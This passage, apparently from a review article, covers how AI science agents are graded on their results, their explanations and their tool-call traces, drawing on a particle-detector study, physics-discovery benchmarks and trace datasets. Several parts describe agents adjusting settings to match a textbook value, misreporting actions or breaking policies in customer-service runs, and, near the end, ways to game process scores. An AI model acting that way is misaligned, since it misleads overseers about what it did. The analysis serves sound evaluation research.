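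The grouping affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that GPT-5.2 does worse with a table of contents. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues combined all their runs on the 158 sound questions and found a loss of 7.9 percentage points. The interval ran from a loss of 14.9 points to a loss of 0.9 when they resampled questions. When they resampled whole scenarios, it ran from a loss of 16.2 points to a gain of 1.0, so these runs alone could not rule out that the format made no difference.

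A better experiment settled the question by comparing the report text and the table of contents on the same simulations. The researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 numerical questions and stopped each one just after its first successful simulation. They continued each run three times with the report text and three times with the table of contents, without letting the agent run PHREEQC again. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the report text and 61.8% with the table of contents. The interval for the loss was 5.2 to 13.9 points, even when they resampled whole scenarios.

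## Right results with wrong explanations in a particle-detector study

The geochemistry questions required only a letter, so an agent could get full marks without explaining anything. Scientists usually also need an explanation, so they can predict where else a result should hold. In *Position*, the physicist Steven Eulig gave coding agents an open question about a simulated particle detector and checked their explanations against their own data. In seven of 28 runs, the agent gave a wrong explanation for a correct result.

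### Telling muons from electrons

The detector is a single light sensor in glacial ice. Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter, sends either an electron or its heavier relative, a muon, past the sensor and records when each photon arrives. The agent had to find out whether these arrival times reveal which particle went past.

Fast charged particles in ice emit light, called Cherenkov radiation, at a fixed angle to their path. A muon at the energy in this study travels in a straight line, so only a short stretch of its path sends light directly to the sensor. Those photons arrive first, within a few nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) of each other. Scattered light and light from electrons that the muon has knocked loose follow. If the particle is an electron instead of a muon, it sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 ns.

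A muon event should therefore have a larger share of its photons right at the start. Eulig measures this with the early-photon fraction,

f(W) = (number of photons with t_i − t_first < W) / N,

where t_i is the arrival time of photon i, t_first is the arrival time of the first photon, N is the number of photons in the event and W is the length of the time window. A window of about 1 ns works best. When the particle passes 10 metres from the sensor, the fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

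An obvious alternative is σ, the standard deviation of the arrival times. At 10 metres, σ is nearly the same for both particles. At 20 and 25 metres, it is 2 to 4 ns larger for muons because of their late light.

### Four prompts and a coding rule

Eulig wrote four prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on each prompt five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each worked on every prompt once. All three models are now out of date. An agent could run up to six simulations of 50 events each.

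- **Open-ended:** the question alone, with a free choice of distances between 10 and 25 metres.
- **Scaffolded:** the question, fixed distances of 10, 20 and 25 metres, and five compulsory steps, one of which was to write down what could be wrong with the conclusions.
- **Fully specified:** the same distances, the formula for the early-photon fraction and the physics behind it.
- **Misleading:** the same distances, instructions to compute both measures, and two background claims. One claim, that σ is larger for muons, is partly right. The other, that electrons have the larger early fraction, is false.

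Eulig classed a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if its result held but its explanation failed. A result held if the agent's method, applied again to the agent's own data at the distances it had offered as evidence, gave the claimed result. An explanation failed if the agent's data contradicted it, or if the agent presented it as general when only one or two distances supported it.

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
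|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Scaffolded | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Fully specified | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The conference abstract of *Position* lists four Gemini cases instead of three. The full paper classifies a fourth run as a plain failure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed an almost complete separation at 10 metres that its own data did not show.

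Eulig presents these runs as evidence that the failure exists but makes no claim about how common it is. The Wilson interval for four out of 20 is 8% to 42%. The totals include runs that could not have met the definition. In seven runs the agent offered no explanation for its final measure, usually because it had simply counted photons, and in seven more Eulig had supplied the correct explanation. In the other 14 runs the agent had to explain its own choice, and in seven of them it got a sound result but gave a wrong explanation.

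### Finding a measure and using one

Claude did not find a timing measure that worked across the range of distances in any of the five open-ended runs. When the prompt included the formula and the physics, Claude in all five runs computed the early-photon fraction correctly, chose a window of 0.5 to 1 ns and warned that the measure looked unreliable at 25 metres. So it could carry out and criticise an analysis that someone else had specified, but did not find that analysis unaided.

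All five agents in the scaffolded runs computed some version of the early fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 ns or longer, which mix the first burst of light with later light. These four found weak separation and gave up on the measure. Two of the five correctly explained that the muon's late photons come from electrons it knocks loose. That implies using a narrow early window, but neither agent chose one.

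Eulig accepts measures other than the early-photon fraction as right answers. Three of the misleading-prompt runs found a measure that worked, and two of these used the timing of the first ten photons instead.

### A window that stretches

Three of the open-ended agents also thought of counting early photons. But they defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of the time between an event's first and last photons, so the window's length varied from event to event.

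| Average share of photons | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative window, 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Relative window, 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond, 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| First nanosecond, 17 m | 0.28 | 0.14 |

At 10 metres, the relative window separates the particles well. The agents attributed this to the electron's compact shower, which they said concentrates its light at the leading edge. This is backwards, because the share of light in the first nanosecond is about twice as large for muons as for electrons. None of the three agents computed this share, although they had the data.

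The real cause is the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. Suppose that 2% of photons arrive very late, whichever particle produced them. The chance that an event with N photons contains at least one late photon is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 25% for 14 photons and 90% for 114. A late photon lengthens the event, so a quarter of the event's duration covers nearly all the other photons. The relative window would therefore separate the particles even if their light had the same timing.

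At 25 metres, both kinds of event have about four photons, and the separation disappears. In a larger sample that Eulig pooled from other runs, the order reverses, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons. A grader who tested the relative window on new events at 10 metres would have passed it.

The three agents had noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims to the distances where the measure worked, but they were wrong about why it worked.

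These three cases depend on Eulig's judgement more than is apparent from the totals. Each agent recommended another measure first and also computed the relative window. One wrote that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", which is true of the fraction it had computed, but Eulig reads such statements as claims about the underlying physics. An annotator who excused all three would count one Claude run out of 20 instead of four.

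### Run 19

Run 19 is a clearer case. The agent had the misleading prompt, including the false claim that electrons have the larger early fraction. It computed the fraction in the first nanosecond and correctly rejected the claim, as did the other four agents with this prompt. Its values were:

| Distance | Early fraction, muons | Early fraction, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
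| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The agent then dismissed the early fraction, saying its direction was not robust, but muons are ahead in every row. It recommended σ instead and claimed that the geometry of a muon's track spreads arrival times by 10 to 15 ns. In its own data, the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 ns for muons, barely more than the 6.52 ns for electrons. The result still counts as correct because σ did separate the particles at the longer distances.

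Eulig also tested the geometric explanation by removing the latest 5% of photons from each event. If the whole track contributed to the spread, this should have made little difference. Instead, the average σ for muons at 10 metres fell from 7.2 to 2.6 ns, so most of the spread came from a few late photons.

The choice of σ was easier to defend than the explanation. In separate samples of 50 events at 25 metres, σ put the particles in the expected order in 21 of 26 cases, while the early-photon fraction did so in only 15. Eulig attributes the fraction's weaker performance at that distance to the shortage of photons. But even with about 500 events of each kind, the fraction averaged 0.428 for one and 0.418 for the other, which is too close to confirm that it works at 25 metres.

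The graphene agent in Chiang and He's study defended its errors when a researcher questioned it, but nobody challenged the agent in run 19. That agent rejected a false statement in the prompt but did not reject its own explanation.

### Testing an explanation at another distance

Eulig proposes a regime-shift test, which checks an explanation under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it. The scaffolded run with Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how it works:

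1. **Extract the explanation.** The agent said that electron showers spread their light out more than muons do, at every distance.
2. **Derive a prediction with a direction.** At 20 metres, σ should be larger for electrons.
3. **Find or simulate the data.** The agent already had them: 9.10 ns for electrons and 10.25 ns for muons.
4. **Compare.** The prediction fails, so a person should review the explanation before anyone relies on it.

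At 10 metres, the same agent's data had matched its explanation, with 5.68 ns for electrons and 4.73 ns for muons.

This test flags four of the seven cases. For the three relative-window cases, Eulig instead recomputed the fraction in the first nanosecond, and the result contradicted the agents' explanation. That check requires already knowing a valid measure, so it suits replications better than new research.

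The tests caught all seven cases, but this is weak evidence that they would catch new ones, because Eulig designed them after classifying the runs. Eulig was also the only annotator, and all the runs used one simulator. The tests also cannot confirm that an explanation is right. A prediction that one number will exceed another has an even chance of being right by luck, and an explanation can be wrong in ways that do not affect the tested condition.

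With small samples, a correct explanation can also fail the test. At 25 metres, the early-photon fraction was not in the expected order in 11 of 26 samples, so a test with 50 events would have flagged Eulig's own explanation about 42% of the time. This kind of noise may explain one of the four flagged runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had called σ robust, and the order reversed in its data at 25 metres, but not in the pooled data. Requiring a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty would reduce such false alarms, but the test would need more simulated events.

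### The case for grading only results

There are good reasons to grade only results. Checking explanations takes expert time, and if an agent will work under the same conditions as in its tests, its record there is what matters to the user. Most people judge weather forecasts by their record too. Durán (2025) defends a philosophical version of this view in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, in which frequent accurate outputs are evidence that an algorithm is reliable.

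A well-chosen question can also make it very hard to reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked for quantities that depend on the details of the physical system, often to several decimal places. They avoided problems with answers such as 0, 1/2 or π, which many different systems share.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right on 49 of them. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two weaker models used formulas from a published paper that are valid only in five dimensions. Their answers were wrong, so checking the answers alone was enough to catch the faulty reasoning.

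Graders who also assess how an agent reached its result can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against requiring particular steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. *EurekaBench* (2026) cautions that a language model judge may accept a confident conclusion without checking that it follows. An agent's written explanation also may not describe how it reached the result, so a grader may be scoring the writing rather than the method.

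Final answers are easier to dispute and recheck. Chandra and colleagues first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found mistakes in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched the model's.

### Claims that reach beyond the tests

Eulig accepts that grading results is enough when the conditions of use match those of the test, but argues that scientific claims usually extend further. Each physics problem in *TheoPhysEval* defines one calculation, and the answer covers only that calculation. But if an agent says muons produce a wider spread of light because of the geometry of their tracks, it is also making a claim about distances, energies and detectors that nobody has simulated. If the explanation is wrong, users can't tell where the result will stop holding.

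The regime-shift test is also a form of outcome grading, since it compares a predicted number with a simulated one. Testing the relative window at 25 metres would have exposed its failure without any discussion of showers. But a grader cannot test every condition. The explanation helps show which conditions would be most informative to test, and where no data exist, it is all users can rely on.

Durán's paper discusses the philosopher Humphreys's related objection that extreme errors should count against an algorithm's reliability even if they are rare. A good average record would not reassure someone whose application is one of the cases where the explanation fails.

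*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scored prediction and explanation separately. Agents experimented in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, then submitted a program that predicted how new particles would move and a written explanation of the law. To pass a world, an agent needed a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, 0.002, but passed only 22% of the worlds on a single attempt because its explanation scores averaged 0.59. Its predictions were usually much better than its explanations, although the error is a geometric mean, which can be low even when predictions are poor in a few worlds.

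In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined traces from three older models across eight scientific domains. In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. This happened most often (82%) in routine workflows such as molecular simulation, where the agents performed best, and least often (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did worse. Ignoring evidence may do little harm when the procedure is already known, so a grader should not assume a result is wrong because the agent ignored evidence.

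### Laws that are both correct and supported

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, required agents to find the right law and support it with experiments. Their agents explored a virtual room containing balls and boxes. In each of 14 versions of the room, the researchers changed one physical law. For example, heavier objects fell more slowly, or two balls swapped colours when they touched. A fifteenth version had ordinary physics.

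The researchers told the agents only to explore freely and report what they learned. Over up to 100 turns, an agent could push, throw and hold objects, and build its own apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. Its final report could include only interpretations already written in its notes, and had to cite the turns supporting each conclusion. This rule kept agents from inventing a neat explanation at the end.

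A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then judged each report in two ways. The law was correct if the agent had identified what the law affected, when it applied and any constants the agent could have measured. The report was supported if the recorded experiments justified all its claims with the certainty stated. A report counted as a discovery only if it passed both tests.

| Model | Correct law | Supported report | Both |
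|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Nine other models | 0–7.1% | 0–19.0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with three runs in each of the 14 altered rooms, or 42 runs per model. If so, GPT-6 Astra found eight correct laws and Claude Opus 5 found seven. A grader who checked only the laws would have seen almost no difference between the models, but seven of Astra's laws had experimental support and none of Opus's did.

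One of Astra's experiments shows how a test can support one explanation over another. A red ball and a blue ball had swapped colours on contact, and swapped back when they touched again. The balls might have been exchanging colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue. Astra brought two red balls together. If they exchanged colours, both would stay red, and if they flipped, both would turn blue. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. The relative-window agents never ran a similar test to distinguish the effect of a shower's timing from a simple difference in photon numbers.

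A cautious report can easily count as supported, however. An agent that made only a few ordinary observations could pass, which helps explain why Astra's support rate was so much higher than its rate of correct laws. In one room, for example, Astra showed that two red balls attracted each other, but did not work out how the force depended on distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way.

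The same rule makes a report with many claims more likely to fail, because every claim needs support and small risks of failure add up, as they did across the stages of Paimon's workflow. Claude Opus 5 explored for 86 turns on average, compared with Astra's 39, so it may have had more claims to justify.

The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models. It came from OpenAI, as did the two models with the highest support rates. That is not evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues used no human graders, but people could check a sample of the verdicts against the recorded experiments.

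Astra's discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6% when the researchers told it that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue. Taking away its ability to build apparatus lowered the rate from 16.7% to 4.8%. Each change amounts to about five runs out of 42, which chance could plausibly produce. Raising the limit to 500 turns did not help, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

The judge counted an explanation as correct if it made the same predictions as the researchers' own for every experiment an agent could perform in the room, even if it described the underlying mechanism differently. This definition avoids some of the disputes about wording that affect Eulig's coding, but a grader can apply it only when someone already knows the law.

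### False alarms in an ordinary room

The room with ordinary physics tested whether agents would report nonexistent strange laws. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from this room (consistent with 13 of 36) for claiming a false law or explaining ordinary behaviour without adequate support. It rejected every report by GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and none by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The judge gave no separate verdict on support in this room, so Opus's clean record here is compatible with its 0% support rate elsewhere.

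In one rejected report, a DeepSeek model claimed that a grey floor tile had less friction than the rest of the floor. It had given a ball equal pushes on and off the tile, and the ball had travelled farther on the tile. But the ball was already moving before each push, and its speed may have differed between pushes. The tile was only decoration, and the agent could have discovered this by letting the ball stop before pushing it.

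## Scoring the tool-call record itself

Yang and colleagues' judge could reject the claim about the grey tile because it had a record of every push. There are several ways to grade the process from such a record, and they can rank the same runs differently.

### Four ways to grade a trace

The invented silicon runs show how the methods differ. Run A went smoothly, and Run B crashed twice. In Run C, the agent found the right value, then coarsened the mesh once and lowered the cutoff twice to match the textbook. Suppose that in Run D the agent lets the program adjust the size of the cube until the internal stress vanishes, instead of fitting a curve. This standard alternative gives the same answer if the cutoff is high enough.

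An expert's reference sequence has five steps: build the crystal, test the cutoff, test the mesh, compute energies at several sizes, and fit the curve.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 5 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Failed calls | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference steps matched in order | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Required checks passed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
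| Changes a judge would call unjustified | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Counting calls and failures is the easiest method because it requires neither an expert nor a reference. But it again penalises Run B and not Run C.

Sequence matching usually relies on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both traces in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. Let L(i, j) be its length for the first i steps of one trace and the first j steps of the other, with L = 0 when either is empty. If step i matches step j, then

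L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1,

and otherwise L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). Dividing the final length by the number of reference steps gives the score. Run D gets only 60% for a valid route. Run C gets full marks because the agent completed the whole reference sequence before it began to spoil the result. Dividing by the length of the longer trace would lower Run C's score to 5/11, but it would also lower Run B's to 5/7.

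A checklist of required steps lists only what every sound approach must include, in any order. The one in the table requires the PBE functional, a converged cutoff test, a converged mesh test, and a reported value computed with settings at least as fine as the converged ones. Only Run C fails, on the last item. It would pass a checklist that required only testing the mesh and the cutoff.

An expert or a language model can also judge each step in context, and so tell the repairs in Run B apart from the unjustified changes in Run C. This method gives the most information but is the hardest to reproduce, because judges may disagree.

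### Call counts and recovery from errors

Shen and colleagues built SciAgentGym, a test environment with 1,780 scientific tools, and compared how often models called tools with how often they succeeded. The correlation was −0.18, so models that made more calls tended to succeed slightly less often. This accounts for about 3% of the variation in success. If each data point is one of the 19 models in the study, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.30, so there may be no relationship.

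Even a strong correlation would not show that making more calls causes failure. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. But GPT-5 is a much stronger model and would probably have solved more tasks regardless of how many calls each made. Failure can also lead to more calls, because an agent that has not found an answer keeps trying.

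Extra calls could help every model and still be associated with lower success overall. Suppose a strong model solves 50% of tasks with three calls and 60% with six, while a weak one solves 10% with 12 calls and 20% with 15. Both models do better with more calls, but the correlation between calls and success across all four results is negative. In SciAgentGym, access to tools raised the average success ratio from 23.3% to 28.3%. Researchers could test whether extra calls do harm by giving one model the same tasks with different limits on calls.

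Shen and colleagues also examined what agents did after 6,617 errors.

| Measure | What it asks about the step after an error | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Did the agent change anything? | 32.9% |
| Tuning | If it changed the inputs to the same tool, did the call succeed? | 6.6% |
| Switching | If it changed to another tool or strategy, did that succeed? | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | Did it avoid repeating the same call and failing again? | 35.7% |

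The typical agent therefore repeated exactly the same action after about two-thirds of its errors. The loop escape metric adds little information, because it equals adaptation plus the share of errors after which an identical call succeeded. Most of the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well recover more often.

All four measures cover only errors that the software reports. If the next call after an error runs, the agent counts as having recovered. Replacing a rejected parameter with an unphysical value that the tool accepts would therefore count as successful tuning.

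### Grading the route or leaving it out

SciAgentGym's path-length score, which discounts longer solutions, ranks the models differently than their success ratios do. GPT-5 had the highest success ratio (41.3%, versus 32.0% for OpenAI's o3), but o3 had the highest path-length score (0.26, versus 0.24 for GPT-5). Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's route is only one valid strategy, so a low score may reflect a different approach rather than a wasteful one.

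*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does not grade how agents reach their results. In its 108 tasks, agents turn scientific data into images, for example of fluid flow or molecules. Language models and coded checks grade the results, and the benchmark also measures time and token use. Scripts and saved states may be available for inspecting failures, but Ai and colleagues leave process grading to future work because assessments of traces are hard to reproduce and keep stable. They also excluded tasks with several valid solutions, since even the results of those would have been hard to grade.

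Ignoring the tool-call record is reasonable when a grader can compare the finished image with a reference. It is riskier for a simulation, which can go wrong without producing an error message.

### Errors in 558 recorded traces

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) presents 558 traces of agents working on 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. Some tasks require a single fact, such as the band gap of gallium arsenide, and others require a new battery material. Few of the tasks resemble the simulations in earlier sections. Each step in a trace has nine fields: its number, the time, the phase of work, the agent's thought, its action, the resulting observation, any error, the reason for any change of strategy, and the agent's confidence.

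Three models attempted every task, and a language model judged their answers.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged successful | 88.6% | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| Tool calls, all tasks | 301 | 465 | 350 |
| Steps with an error, per trace | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The success ratios are too close to separate the models, but Claude had about 30 times as many errors per trace as GPT-5.4. Bansal and Balaji conclude that grading only the output misses important differences in how models work.

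The size of the gap calls for some caution because Claude had about 310 steps with errors and made only 350 tool calls, so most of its calls may have failed. The errors could come from incompatibilities between Claude's code and the software that ran it, as well as from the model's own mistakes. Claude still succeeded on 84% of the tasks, so many of its answers probably did not depend on the failed calls. For example, a model can recall the band gap of gallium arsenide without running anything.

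Bansal and Balaji also counted reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "mistake" and "let me correct". By this measure, 51 of GPT-5.4's 61 errors were reasoning errors. But the search counts mistakes that an agent notices and openly corrects, and misses those it never notices. Including reasoning errors reduces the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 from about 30-fold to less than eightfold.

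Bansal and Balaji tried to predict success from eight summary features of each trace, including the numbers of steps, calls and errors. They trained five kinds of statistical model, and none beat always predicting the most common outcome. That rule was right 69.3% of the time, but on the 363 judged traces it would have been right 87.3% of the time, because that share succeeded. The test may instead have used an earlier set of 127 traces graded against known answers, since 88 out of 127 is 69.3%. Either way, the result applies only to summary features, which don't distinguish a misspelt keyword from a failed convergence test.

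In 68.1% of the traces with errors, the first error came at the first step. Bansal and Balaji suggest that monitoring early tool calls could therefore prevent most failures. But the median trace had only two steps, and a tool error often did not lead to a wrong answer.

### What a written thought can prove

The thought field shows what the model wrote at a given point, but not whether those words describe what led to the next action. The same is true of the confidence field, which contains the model's own estimate.

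Fields that the software fills in, such as the tool's output, are better evidence, but a grader has to know how each tool worked. The three main models made 128 calls to a tool labelled as a web search, but the search was simulated, and the models supplied the results from their own knowledge. A search in the record therefore does not show that the agent consulted a source.

An agent's written thoughts can still be useful when a grader compares them with the tool-call record. If an agent announces a convergence test but never runs one, the grader can identify the discrepancy without knowing what the agent intended. If an agent predicts a result before the calculation starts, the timestamps show that it did not adjust the prediction afterwards.

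Using a language model to judge an agent's thoughts adds another uncertainty. Bansal and Balaji had two models rate 60 traces and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.71 for reasoning quality and 0.63 for correctness. The models may share biases, so their agreement does not show that their ratings were right. Bansal and Balaji plan to have human experts rate 120 traces.

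### A missing check for saddle points

Sometimes the evidence in a trace is a step the agent left out. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases in quantum chemistry.

To find a molecule's shape, a program moves the atoms until the forces on them vanish. The forces also vanish at a saddle point, where the energy would fall if the atoms moved in a particular direction. For a vibration along one direction, the frequency is

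ω = √(k/m),

where k is the curvature of the energy and m is the effective mass that moves. At a saddle point, k is negative in at least one direction, so that frequency is an imaginary number. Chemists therefore calculate the frequencies and check that none is imaginary. Without this check, the energy of a saddle point looks like any other energy.

The El Agente Gráfico system restricts its agent to a map of permitted calculations, which includes this check and a way to repair the structure. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-5 only code execution and web search, and recorded one trace for each of two tasks. In the task on three inorganic compounds, the agent never calculated the frequencies. In the other, which was to predict the acidity of chlorofluoroacetic acid, it calculated them to obtain a free energy but did not check whether any were imaginary. A checklist that required only a frequency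 calculation would have caught the first omission but not the second.

Both times the agent left out the check for saddle points, its answer was also wrong. It made chlorine trifluoride a flat triangle instead of a T shape, and in the other case it calculated an acidity value (pKa) of −5.0, when the accepted range was −2.70 to 1.50. The check might have exposed the first error, because a symmetrical shape that is not the stable one is often a saddle point. The acidity was wrong because the agent had combined the energies by an inaccurate method. The trace shows whether the agent checked for saddle points, which a final list of energies would not. With only one trace per task, we can't tell from this test how often an agent would leave the check out.

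Bai and colleagues also ran a larger test of the full system, running eight models 120 times each. Ordinary code graded the numbers, and GPT-4o graded the whole trace against a rubric. Qwen3-Max got perfect numerical scores in 55% of its runs, but got both a perfect numerical score and at least 90% on the rubric in 39%. About 29% of its numerically perfect runs therefore fell short on the rubric, compared with almost none of GPT-5's. Some of these runs may have lost marks for poor reports, because the rubric covers reporting as well as method.

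For the inorganic compounds, an agent could skip the saddle-point check and still score at least 80%, because the check falls under a 20% criterion that also covers two tests of convergence.

### Broken rules behind successful outcomes

Customer-service agents are a useful comparison because companies write down the rules their agents must follow. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, checked traces from τ-bench for four kinds of consistency, each of which has an equivalent in simulation.

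| What the grader compares | Customer service | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and rules | Refund only eligible orders | Keep the requested functional |
| Statements about rules and the rules themselves | Describe the refund policy correctly | State the right convergence limit |
| Claimed and actual actions | Cancel an order before saying so | Test the mesh before saying so |
| Reported data and tool output | Quote the listed price | Report the energy in the output file |

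Cao and colleagues also checked whether the agent followed the user's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one of these six requirements. When the researchers disqualified those runs, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all four runs fell to between 2% and 24%.

These rates depend on the judge, GPT-5, which also graded its own runs. Every violation also counts equally, so an agent that misquotes a rule without affecting the outcome fails just like one that makes an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark too, including contradictory scoring and accidental successes.

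A grader can often tell whether a violation mattered by correcting it and repeating the calculation. For example, if an agent skipped a frequency calculation, the grader can run it on the saved structure. If it finds no imaginary frequencies, the omission did not affect that result. Skipping the check could still lead to a wrong result next time, so the omission belongs in the agent's record even if the grader accepts the answer.

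### Checking 18,028 tool calls

Reading every step becomes impractical in a long project. In *El Agente en acción* (Gustin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents spent five weeks looking for ways to extend the lifetime of a molecular qubit, a molecule that stores quantum information in the spin of an electron. The agents made 18,028 tool calls, which would take a person about 300 hours to read at one minute per call.

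Gustin and colleagues kept a central ledger of hypotheses, forecasts and results. Only a separate program could enter a lifetime in it, after recalculating the value from the submitted vibrations and electronic data. This would catch an invented or miscopied lifetime. But the program used the same code as the rest of the project, so it would reproduce any error in that code. Comparison with experiment is a separate check. For the original compound, the calculated lifetime was 1.76 microseconds and the measured lifetime was 3.37.

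The program also tested whether each new crystal still had the vibration the agents had targeted. It found no match in a version containing iodine, so the ledger gives the calculated lifetime but not which vibrations account for the change.

Bai and colleagues separate the questions of whether the data have the required form, whether the steps follow a defined procedure, and whether the evidence answers the scientific question. Software can answer the first two for every call. It can also compare reported numbers with output files and confirm that a forecast came before the calculation. The third question requires expert judgement. Gustin and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the evidence supported each claimed milestone, but people would still need to check a sample of its verdicts.

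If a share q of the calls is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n calls includes at least one faulty call follows the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − q)^n. If 1% of calls are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the whole project could still have about 180 faulty calls even if a sample of 300 contains none. If only one call in the project was faulty, the sample would have a 1.7% chance of including it.

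Reviewers would therefore do better to read every decision behind a reported result and sample the rest at random. They should also compare some of the agents' summaries with the full logs, because in 1,279 of 1,365 cases an agent started work from a summary of what had happened before, and an error in it could have affected everything that followed.

### Appearances and exploration

An agent can improve some process scores without improving its work. Bansal and Balaji's overall score averages four components, which include taking few steps, making few errors and using many different tools. Suppose the maximum is 30 steps and four tools. A pointless search with a new tool would lower the score by 1/120 for the extra step but raise it by 1/16 for the variety. The net gain of 0.054 is more than twice the published gap between Claude (0.724) and the other two models (0.747). An extra convergence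 test with a tool the agent had already used would only lower the score. An agent could also reduce its count of reasoning errors by avoiding the word "mistake".

Scores that reward taking fewer steps can discourage useful checks. In one of Bai and colleagues' tasks, 10% of the marks are for performing "just the right number of calculations". An agent that ran an extra calculation to confirm a surprising result could lose those marks.

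An efficiency score might discourage tests like the one on the iodine compound. The agent chose this compound to test an explanation and expected it to have a shorter lifetime than the original. The calculation confirmed this for crystals whose vibrations have broadly spread frequencies, but for crystals with sharply defined frequencies, the calculated lifetime was 22% to 53% longer than the original's. The agent would have missed this result if it had tested only compounds it expected to be improvements.

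Mistakes may also be useful for training. Shen and colleagues trained one version of a small model on traces that included errors and corrections, and another only on traces without errors. The first solved 30.1% of 259 tasks and the second 26.6%. The gap is about nine tasks, so it could be due to chance.

These objections are strongest against scores that combine many features or reward a particular style. They are weaker against a short list of steps that a sound result requires, because a convergence test appears in the tool-call record only if the agent runs it. The grader also has to check that the agent used the results of these steps. In the acidity task, the agent calculated the frequencies but never checked them for imaginary values.
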